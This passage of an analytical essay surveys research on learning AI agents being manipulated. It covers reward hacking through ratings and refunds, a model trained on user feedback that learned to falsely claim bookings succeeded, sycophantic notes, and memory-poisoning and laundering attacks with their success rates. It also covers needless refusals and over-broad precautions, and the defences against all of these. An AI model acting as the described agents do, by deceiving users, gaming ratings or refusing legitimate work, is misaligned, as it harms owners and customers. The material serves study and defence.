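People also seem to mind a loss more when another person causes it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people would enter a lottery with at least a 37% chance of winning, but would take the corresponding risk with a person only if there was at least a 54% chance that the person was trustworthy. A later study only partly replicated this. If a shop agent raised its threshold by the same 17 points, from 0.60 to 0.77, it would refuse its first customer, because its estimate starts at 0.67.

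No one has shown that language models share this aversion to betrayal. But they learn from human writing, which contains many stories of wary victims, so an agent that records being swindled might act as those victims do. This is somewhat like what happened with the agents that read about users hurt by lenient feedback and then invented flaws in sound arguments.

### How much suspicion pays

Some suspicion is warranted. Many of the shop agents' losses came from believing strangers, and a trick that works tends to attract more attempts, as it did with Claudius. Vohs, Baumeister and Chin expect people to be more vigilant when the other side knows much more than they do or stands to gain an unusual amount, and an agent could reasonably do the same.

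How much suspicion pays depends on how common cheats are. Let h be the share of customers who are hostile, f the share of honest customers the agent wrongly refuses, and g the profit from an honest customer. False alarms then cost, per customer,

(1 − h) × f × g

If the agent refuses a share d of hostile customers, each of whom would have cost it L, its suspicion saves h × d × L per customer. The two are equal when

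h = fg / (fg + dL)

and suspicion pays only when the share of hostile customers is higher than this. Take the earlier shop, with g at $10 and L at $15, and a wary agent that refuses 90% of cheats and 10% of honest customers. Its suspicion pays once more than 6.9% of customers are hostile.

| Hostile share | Cost of false alarms per 1,000 customers | Fraud prevented | Net gain from suspicion | Honest share of those refused |
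|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 | $135 | −$855 | 92% |
| 5% | $950 | $675 | −$275 | 68% |
| 10% | $900 | $1,350 | +$450 | 50% |
| 40% | $600 | $5,400 | +$4,800 | 14% |

If 10% of customers are hostile, as in the lock-out example, this moderate suspicion earns the shop an extra $450 per thousand customers, while refusing everyone costs it $7,500. Refusing everyone would pay only if more than 40% of customers were hostile. A reliable check that costs 20 cents does better than either, because it turns no honest customers away and pays for itself once 1.3% of customers are hostile.

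These figures assume that a wrongful refusal loses only one sale. If the honest customer would otherwise have returned nine more times, g is $100, and suspicion is worthwhile only if the hostile share exceeds about 43%. Wrongful refusals also do more harm in long tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how, in models trained to resist attacks, one needless refusal can cause repeated retries until the agent runs out of steps. An agent that wrongly refused 2% of harmless steps would refuse at least once in about a third of honest 20-step tasks.

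The share of customers who are hostile can also change, and a loss is evidence that it has. Suppose 4% of customers are normally hostile, but there is a 10% chance that swindlers have started to target the shop, in which case half of all customers are hostile. After one cheat, the chance that the shop is a target rises to 58% and the expected hostile share to 31%, so the agent should be much warier of the next customer, whoever it is. If the next five customers are honest, the chance falls to 5% and the expected hostile share to about 6.3%, just below the point at which suspicion is worthwhile. An agent that refused everyone after the first cheat would never find out that those five were honest.

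## When the exploiter supplies the reward

A customer breaks a lamp and asks a shop's agent for his $40 back. The agent refunds him, he gives it five stars, and it records in its notes that the refund earned that rating. The next customer with a weak claim also gets a refund and gives five stars. After a month, the notes show that refunds nearly always bring high ratings and refusals rarely do, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one.

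Every entry in the agent's memory is true, so an owner who searched the notes for planted facts or instructions would find nothing to delete. The notes omit only that each refund cost the shop $40, which the ratings left out too. Whoever controls the outcomes an agent learns from can train it, and customers can do this without intending to, because honest people also like refunds.

### Ratings and refunds

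Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent of this kind for 100 rounds. It ran on Qwen2.5-72B and kept a record of its past actions and the ratings they received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests and counted the unsafe responses. The count stayed steady until round 60, then rose sharply. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

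Such simulations are hard to repeat often enough for reliable statistics, so the main test used records the researchers wrote themselves. Each of its 40 cases, from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, combined a history of actions and feedback with a new request. In one medical case, an agent with such a history told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 followed their records and did what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the records, none of the seven models tested ever did so, which shows that the records caused the harm. The 60% figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in real shops, because the researchers designed the cases to tempt the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst despite its strong general abilities.

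Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment, meaning that the agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. When they told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules and to base their decisions on the current situation, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Feedback that covers only part of the job

Feedback can mislead an agent even when everyone who gives it is honest. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down strategies that helped. With those strategies in context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had rewarded it for writing harmful code.

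SEABench, the benchmark from Das and colleagues, examines this in a simulated personal assistant with access to someone's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first worked on tasks it could learn from, then took safety tests with learning switched off. While it was learning, it got feedback on whether it had completed each task but never on whether it had done so safely. Afterwards it completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that couldn't change themselves. It also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

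The second comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for cases in which only the learning agent failed. Across every version of a task they tried during the search, the learning agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies in 833 (24%). Even these figures are biased towards showing a difference, since the researchers kept revising the tests to produce one. The results are reasonable evidence that learning from such feedback made agents less safe, but they give a poor estimate of how much.

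Agents that changed their own tools failed most often, in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for those that changed their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memory. One agent ended up with a tool that removed private details only on request, instead of by default. Other agents treated pressure for speed or completeness as permission to skip confirmation. A customer could push a shop agent the same way by praising quick service and complaining about every check, and his complaints might look ordinary.

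Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. For one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55% of failures caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

### From a user's opinion to a standing rule

A user can steer an agent without rating it, because models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with people to please them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether this agreement lasts. They ran 16 models in two agent frameworks on 1,600 tasks each. In the first chat of each task, a user made a doubtful claim. The agent then answered three neutral questions in a fresh session, where it could know about the claim only from its own notes.

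In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent correctly noted that the user preferred a keep-everything method. Later, when it had to write a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item.

Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. An agent that agrees readily may be more likely both to save a claim and to repeat it, which would widen this gap. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as a fact. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user.

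Whether agents saved a claim depended a lot on how the user phrased it. In one of the frameworks, Hermes-Agent, agents saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a note they had written, but only 23% of those presented as a personal opinion.

The newest models are better at disagreeing with users in conversation. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest generation, a claim saved in the agent's notes raised the rate from 16.8% to 40.8%, a larger proportional increase than in the previous generation. As models improve in conversation, more of the remaining risk comes from the notes.

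Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one of the newer models, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, failures on related questions fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when users took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when users asked the agent to correct or delete the note. A strong instruction not to save such claims cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and overall failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. The drop in saved claims can account for only about two of those six points. The instruction probably also made the remaining notes more careful, because fewer of them overstated the claim.

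### When feedback reaches the weights

Some developers also train models on users' ratings. In an early study of the risks, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

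The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety examples improved its scores on standard safety tests but otherwise didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

In another setting, some simulated users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. In this simulation the model exploited the users, rather than the other way round, but a small group of customers who reward undeserved refunds might similarly teach a shop agent to favour people like them. If they made up 2% of customers, an owner who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none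 of theirs.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single malicious user could achieve with only prompts and votes. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture of that user's votes and ordinary feedback. On two-choice questions about invented things, such as an animal called a wag, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

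The effect was much weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. They mostly gave the same answers as before training, and only 16% of answers were false even when the malicious user supplied half of 10,000 training examples. Insecure code was easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the models' solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than they implant new facts. A shop agent's readiness to say yes is one such habit.

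Other people's votes offered less protection than one might expect from the earlier example with the single weight θ, where one bad concession in 1,000 conversations made almost no difference. Training on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which a model chose a false piece of financial news from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them. Commercial systems may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

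### A patient opponent

Most of these agents learned in fairly crude ways, so a better learning rule might seem to be the answer. Economists and computer scientists have studied rules with a guarantee called no regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines a learner's average regret over T rounds as

Regret = (1/T) [maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action the learner took in round t, and uₜ(a) is the reward action a would have earned in that round. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action every round. A no-regret rule brings this gap towards zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

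A no-regret agent that can refuse to trade won't lose to a money pump indefinitely, because refusing every trade would have cost it nothing. But this holds only if its payoffs are measured in money. If its payoffs are customer ratings, an agent that refunds everyone and always gets five stars has no regret, however much money its owner loses.

Even an agent with the right payoffs can lose out to a patient opponent. Many standard no-regret rules are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this.

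Suppose an agent can buy one item a day for 1,200 days. The item is worth 25 cents to the agent's owner on half the days, 50 cents on a quarter of them and $1 on the rest, and the agent keeps a separate running total for each kind of day. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $300. Instead, he gives the item away for 600 days and then charges $1.

| Worth of the item | Number of days | Gain while it is free | Days the agent then pays $1 | Final gain |
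|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 600 | $75 | 100 | $0 |
| 50 cents | 300 | $75 | 150 | $0 |
| $1 | 300 | $150 | 150 | $150 |

On the 25-cent days, the agent loses 75 cents each time it pays $1, but it keeps buying until it has lost the $75 it gained earlier. On the 50-cent days, its gains last until the end. The seller earns $400, and the agent ends up $150 ahead. If it had taken the free items and then refused to pay more than an item was worth, it would have ended up $300 ahead.

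The agent still has no regret, because always buying or never buying on any one kind of day would not have left it better off. All the prices in its records are also correct. With a more elaborate scheme, the seller can take nearly all of the $600 the items are worth. Even if the agent never bids more than an item is worth to it, the seller can make $350 by starting with a high price and lowering it later.

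Only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop sooner. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a run of high prices will last or is a passing anomaly.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the result beyond sales. It compares the opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most he could earn per round if he announced a fixed, possibly random strategy and the learner gave its best response. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least roughly this much against any no-regret learner. In some games he can earn more against a mean-based learner, as in this example with three actions.

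| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's payoff, first half | just above 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Learner's payoff, second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opponent's payoff, second half | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The learner plays Left in the first half, which earns the opponent nothing. Halfway through, the opponent changes his move. Left's total payoff soon falls below Right's. Middle is now the learner's best action, but its total still includes the losses it would have made in the first half, so the learner plays Right almost until the end. The opponent averages about 1 per round over the whole game, although the Stackelberg value is 0. Much as in the hot stove effect, the learner avoids Middle because of earlier results that no longer apply.

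### Learning rules that cap the gain

The usual reply is that a learner can follow a stricter standard, called no swap regret. Average swap regret is

Swap regret = (1/T) max_π Σₜ [uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

where π is any rule for replacing each action with another, such as "whenever you played Right, play Middle". In the three-action game, playing Middle throughout would have earned the learner nothing overall, so its ordinary regret is close to zero. But replacing Right with Middle would have earned it 1 more in nearly every round of the second half, so its swap regret is about 0.5 a round. A learner with no swap regret would have switched to Middle much sooner.

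Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner in the long run. Hartline describes a method that turns any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. For buyers whose valuations change, Braverman and colleagues offer a similar remedy, in which the agent also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as it does when the item is worth less. On the 50-cent days, it would notice that it would have done better to stop when it stopped on the 25-cent days. Against buyers who learn this way, the seller can't do better than his best fixed price, which earns him $300 in the example.

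Ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the learner has only two actions and its payoffs, unlike the buyer's, don't depend on changing circumstances. It is also enough when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in a swindle where the trader gains exactly what the agent loses. In most trade, however, both sides can gain.

The cap limits what an opponent gains by changing his behaviour over time. It doesn't stop him making a good profit with a fixed strategy, and it depends on the agent's payoffs reflecting what its owner cares about. It can also take a long time to matter. For one standard rule choosing between two actions with payoffs of up to $1, the bound Hartline gives guarantees an average regret below one cent only after about 28,000 rounds. The rule may do better in practice, but a shop agent might never have that many dealings with one supplier.

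More complicated interactions, such as those with several moves or private information, require a stronger condition. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) calls this condition "no profile swap regret" and proves that it prevents manipulation in a wide class of games.

Protection gets harder when several agents face the same opponent, such as sellers on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may still be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each has no swap regret. The paper constructs rules for the sellers that prevent this, but they have to coordinate on those rules and compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which none of them gains by changing alone) in every round. It also proves that, under a standard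 assumption about computation, no method can give this protection efficiently in every game. If the sellers could share private random numbers, the problem would reduce to the case of a single learner. That might be practical for copies of one firm's agent, but competing firms may not trust each other enough or may face legal limits on sharing information.

Agents that learn from notes have none of these guarantees, and they may be easier to train than the learners in the theory. The seller in the pricing example had to give items away for 600 days, whereas Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent changed after one well-rated refund.

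### Learning how to steer a learner

The opponents in these proofs plan ahead because they know how the learner works. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to anticipate and influence what the other player learns. Researchers developed it partly to help learning agents reach better outcomes together, but an exploiter could use the same skill.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the first tests with language models. The researchers used a training method called ShapeLLM to turn one of two learning agents into a shaper, and found that it could influence the other's learning through interaction alone. The method is model-free, so the shaper doesn't need a description of how the other agent learns. The shaper presumably needs a lot of practice against a learning agent, which an exploiter might get more easily from a private copy of a shop's agent than from the shop itself.

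## When the exploiter writes the memory

Memory poisoning puts something false or harmful into an agent's notes. This differs from the case of a customer who gives five stars for refunds, which changes what a shop's agent learns but leaves its notes true. Suppose a stranger emails the agent a false accusation that Marsh, one of the shop's suppliers, has been sending other shops empty boxes. If the agent stores the accusation as a lesson about fraud, it may stop buying from Marsh. Another email might lead it to note that it no longer has to check Marsh's invoices, and it would then pay a forged one. Poisoning can therefore make an agent too suspicious or too easy to cheat, depending on what it stores.

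An agent that never stored anything it heard from outsiders would be safe from both emails. But it would also miss genuine warnings, so it could learn about each trick only after losing money to it.

### Stored, retrieved and acted on

A planted entry does harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured these stages separately for six models. The attacker could change a document that the user asked the assistant to read, such as a news article or a legal filing, but had no access to the memory.

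When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of 500 false memories about things like the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of another 200 false memories designed to change what the assistant does with its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Sonnet stored 6.5%. When a separate program decided what to keep, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% for the first set and 46.5% for the second.

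The researchers then started new sessions without the document, with the false memory stored among harmless ones. When the assistant retrieved a false memory about tool use for a request on the same topic, it acted on that memory in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the range was 6% to 17%. Both ranges apply only when the memory has been stored and retrieved. For three of the models, the table multiplies the rates of storing, retrieving and acting on the memory when a separate program manages the memory and the later request is on the same topic.

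| Model | Stored | Retrieved once stored | Acted on once retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | about 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | about 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | about 3% |

Pulipaka and colleagues estimate 3% to 66% for the whole chain across the six models, and at most 5% for unrelated requests.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted an attack as successful once its entry was in memory, which happened in 50.46% of cases on average. Stored entries influenced a later session in 41.05% of cases on average. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes influenced a later session.

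The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software. Hermes stores information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model decides to search for them. The kind of forgetfulness that kept Luna, the San Francisco shop manager, from applying its own handbook would also partly protect an agent from planted entries.

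Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found less variation in storage. They tested five memory designs with four models on 16 scenarios, using agents that already held memories of a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agents did. Only two designs sometimes failed to store the harmful content, because they rewrite information before saving it and lost that content in the process.

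### How an entry loses its source

When the email about Marsh arrives, the agent can see that it comes from a stranger. If the agent writes "Marsh sends empty boxes" in its notes, in a later session it will find the accusation among things it learned from its own dealings, and the accusation will seem more credible even though there is no new evidence for it.

Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. Laundering can also happen when a trusted tool repeats an outsider's text, or when several planted entries seem to confirm each other. In tests on eight leading models, up to 68% of laundering attacks succeeded against existing kinds of defence, which judge an entry by its content or by a record of how the agent derived it.

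Agents also lose track of sources when nobody is attacking them, as Mao and colleagues found with users' opinions. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *OEP* that agents often check outside text more strictly than rules they have written themselves. A shop agent might therefore doubt the email when it arrives but trust its own summary of it a month later.

### False lessons about fraud

No published study seems to have planted a false accusation against an honest supplier in an agent's memory and measured whether the agent then refused to deal with that supplier. There is more evidence on entries that make an agent compliant. Dash and colleagues give the example of an agent that records skipping a security check at login as its user's preference, then skips the check in every later session. They also tested invented records of successful jobs. Hermes stored 73% of these, and 35% of the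 stored records influenced what it did later. OpenClaw stored 32%, and 12% of those influenced its later behavior. A false record that the shop had always paid Marsh without checking the invoice could work the same way.

The research on suspicion is less direct. Wang and colleagues gave agents problems with correct but unusual solutions, along with warnings of severe consequences for solving them any other way. The agents turned the solutions into general rules and applied them where they didn't work. An agent running on GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9% to 28.6% accuracy on maths problems and from 93.1% to 69.4% on medical ones. On tasks that involved using tools, it still got 96.5% right, but took 3.1 steps on average instead of 1.3. Every solution the agents saw was correct, so checking the facts would not have prevented the harm. A true story about one dishonest supplier could likewise lead a shop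 agent to take needless precautions with every supplier.

Noor and Jiang's defence learned its overly broad rule from an attack that had really succeeded. Noor and Jiang also tried to fool the defence with ten forged reports of harm, but it rejected them all because it checked what the agent had actually done. An agent may therefore be hard to mislead about its own conduct, but its logs can't show whether Marsh sent empty boxes to another shop.

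Noor and Jiang also cite a poisoning test of Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks. At a poisoning rate of 20%, poisoning mainly increased wrongful refusals, which rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The share of attacks that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

A false accusation may also last longer than a false reassurance. If the agent stops checking invoices, the losses will eventually appear in the accounts, but if it stops buying from Marsh, it will never see the full boxes that would prove the accusation wrong, which is the hot stove effect again.

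### How well the attacks work outside the laboratory

Many of these tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory, which makes a planted entry easy to retrieve. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack meant to make a medical records agent return the wrong patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The experiment used one pair of patients and two small models, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it suggests that a shop agent with many records of good deliveries from Marsh would be harder to turn against Marsh than against a new supplier.

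The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers planted one text in one tool result and followed the agent through a series of ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems this way. In 93 series that each stayed within one area, such as banking or travel, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tailored the text to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

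In another 31 series, the tasks came from several areas and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The range fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Mixing the tasks explains part of the drop, but every system also did better than in mixed series without the earlier conversations. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs against the most affected system. An agent that pays hundreds of invoices could lose a lot of money by acting on a planted entry just once.

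By November 2026, most of the public evidence still came from researchers testing attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues planted a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of two live assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. They chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so these figures don't show how often a new attack would succeed. Dash and colleagues list demonstrations against Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report from Microsoft's security team about people manipulating AI memory for profit, which suggests that the technique had begun to spread beyond research.

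Some newer models may be harder to poison. In Pulipaka and colleagues' attack, Kimi K2.6 stored 95% of the false memories about users. Its successor, Kimi K3, resisted all 16 of Noor and Jiang's attempts to plant an instruction. But the attacks were different, so the improvement may be smaller than these results suggest.

### Screening what the agent stores

An owner could have software check each entry before the agent stores it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such a filter on a memory of long chat histories. He added 360 ordinary false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account, which made up about 1.2% of the memory. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but blocked none of the 360 false statements, because it had no information showing they were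 false. To reject the accusation against Marsh, a filter would need information about how Marsh behaves.

Dash and colleagues measured how many attacks four filters of this kind caught and how many harmless inputs they wrongly flagged. The best filter caught 67.7% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs, but it caught only 42.5% of attacks that looked like ordinary information. If it performed equally well overall on 1,000 notes, ten of them planted, it would block about seven planted notes and ten genuine ones. Another filter caught 52.3% of attacks and flagged 45% of harmless inputs, so it would block about five planted notes and 446 genuine ones.

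*MemPoison* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Poisoned memories corrupted 55% to 67% of answers from ten undefended agents, but cleaning the memory reduced this to 27%. When nothing had been planted, agents with this defence still answered about 93% of questions correctly, within the range they achieved without it.

An owner could also let the memory hold facts but not rules. Torres and colleagues built a defence that leans this way. In its middle setting, a language model gives each candidate entry four scores from 0 to 1: u for usefulness, r for reliability, t for how much it resembles an instruction, and o for how well the system can identify and trust its origin. The software stores the entry only if

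0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

Suppose two entries come from an untrusted email with an o of 0.2. The accusation against Marsh is phrased as a fact, so t is 0 and it passes the second test whatever its source. If the model scores it as useful but unreliable, with u at 1 and r at 0, the first test gives 0.6 and the agent stores it. The advice "check every invoice against the order" is an instruction, so t is 1, the second test gives 0.8, and the agent rejects it even though it is good advice.

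The same test would reject an instruction to stop checking Marsh's invoices. Keeping rules out of memory therefore protects an agent better against false reassurance than against false accusations, but it also stops the agent from learning useful procedures from outsiders. Torres and colleagues add a second check at retrieval, which discards claims from untrusted outsiders that the agent can't verify. That check should discard the accusation, but it would also discard a true warning about a dishonest supplier. They report that their defence greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

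Testing a rule before storing it, as Tang and colleagues do, can keep some true lessons that a strict filter would reject. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, such tests raised the share of legitimate requests that the agent completed from 52% to 88%, but only from 44% to 60% with another model. In some cases the agent still refused even though the rule already included the right exception, so correcting a rule doesn't always correct the behaviour. Such tests also can't establish whether a particular supplier cheated someone.

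### Recording where an entry came from

If software labels each entry with its source, the agent can give more weight to trusted ones. Karunanidhi's system ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. Entries from the user's own conversations get 0.7 for trust and those from untrusted sources get 0. An untrusted entry therefore ranks above a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

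0.7 × (weight on trust) / (weight on similarity)

With the system's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold was 0.175. The false statements closely matched the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the threshold, so they still scored higher. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly.

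| Weight on trust | False statements planted | False statements planted, plus harmless untrusted entries | True answers from untrusted sources, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 31.7% | 85.8% |
| 0.15 | 31.7% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.35 | 47.5% | 70.0% | 4.2% |

The lower weight made almost no difference to the attack. The higher weight helped, partly because it also removed harmless entries that would have distracted the agent. But with it, the agent retrieved none of the true answers when they came from untrusted sources. Genuine fraud warnings often come from such sources, so a shop agent with this setting could miss most of them.

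Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that may come from untrusted sources, but he hasn't tested it. The limit would have to be low. The planted statements made up only 20% of what the undefended agent retrieved, so a 20% limit could have let in all of them.

A system can also keep a trust score for each source, as Bhardwaj's does for agents that share a memory. One version of his scoring rule adds 0.01 when an agent's entries are consistent and subtracts 0.02 when they contradict the record. This could backfire if the false entry comes first, because an agent that later reported Marsh's good deliveries would contradict the record and lose trust. Sunil and colleagues found that the cut-off for trust scores is hard to set, because the system blocks every entry if it is too strict and misses subtle attacks if it is too lenient.

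Filters can discard useful memories even when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with nothing planted in them. One defence had a model judge each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 discarded memories found good reason to distrust only two. The defence used only 3% more tokens, and accuracy didn't measurably fall, probably because the agent often had other memories to answer from. A shop may have only one note about a particular swindler, so losing it could matter more.

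### Asking for confirmation

Louck's system uses the source of an entry to decide what the agent may do with it. Only information from the owner or a trusted tool can justify an action such as a payment. A note the agent writes from an outsider's information can't justify one either, however the agent words it. If an outsider's email gives a new bank account for Marsh, the agent can pay into it only if two independent trusted sources confirm the account or the owner approves that exact payment.

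Across the eight models, no attack succeeded against this system, and it didn't block any of the legitimate tasks in the tests. The result depends on the software labelling every source correctly, and a hacked tool that the owner still trusts could defeat that. The guarantee also covers only actions with serious consequences. The system should stop the agent from paying a forged invoice, but if the agent believes the accusation and quietly stops ordering from Marsh, there is no payment to block.

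An owner could close this gap by asking to approve any note that would make the agent drop a supplier or a check. That would take some of the owner's time, and the owner might not know whether the accusation was true either. But the owner could phone Marsh or look at past deliveries before the agent acts on the note.

### Expiry and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a planted entry can do harm, but it also removes true lessons. If the note about the fake code SPRING50 expires after 90 days, a customer can use the code again.

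A planted entry can also influence an agent after it expires, because an agent that acts on the entry may write a new record of what it did, with a new date and no mention of the original source. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tailored texts, agents retrieved such later records in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which they retrieved any poisoned entry, depending on the memory system.

This also makes rollback difficult. Bhardwaj's system records who created each entry and every later change, so an owner who discovers a dishonest source can isolate everything it wrote. But suppose the shop agent stores the accusation against Marsh on day 10, and the owner discovers on day 40 that it is false. Restoring the memory from day 9 would also erase every true lesson since, just as restoring old weights would. Deleting only the accusation would keep those lessons but might leave a note from day 25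 that reads "we no longer buy from Marsh". To find that note, the owner would need a system like Louck's, in which the agent's own notes keep the label of the email they came from.
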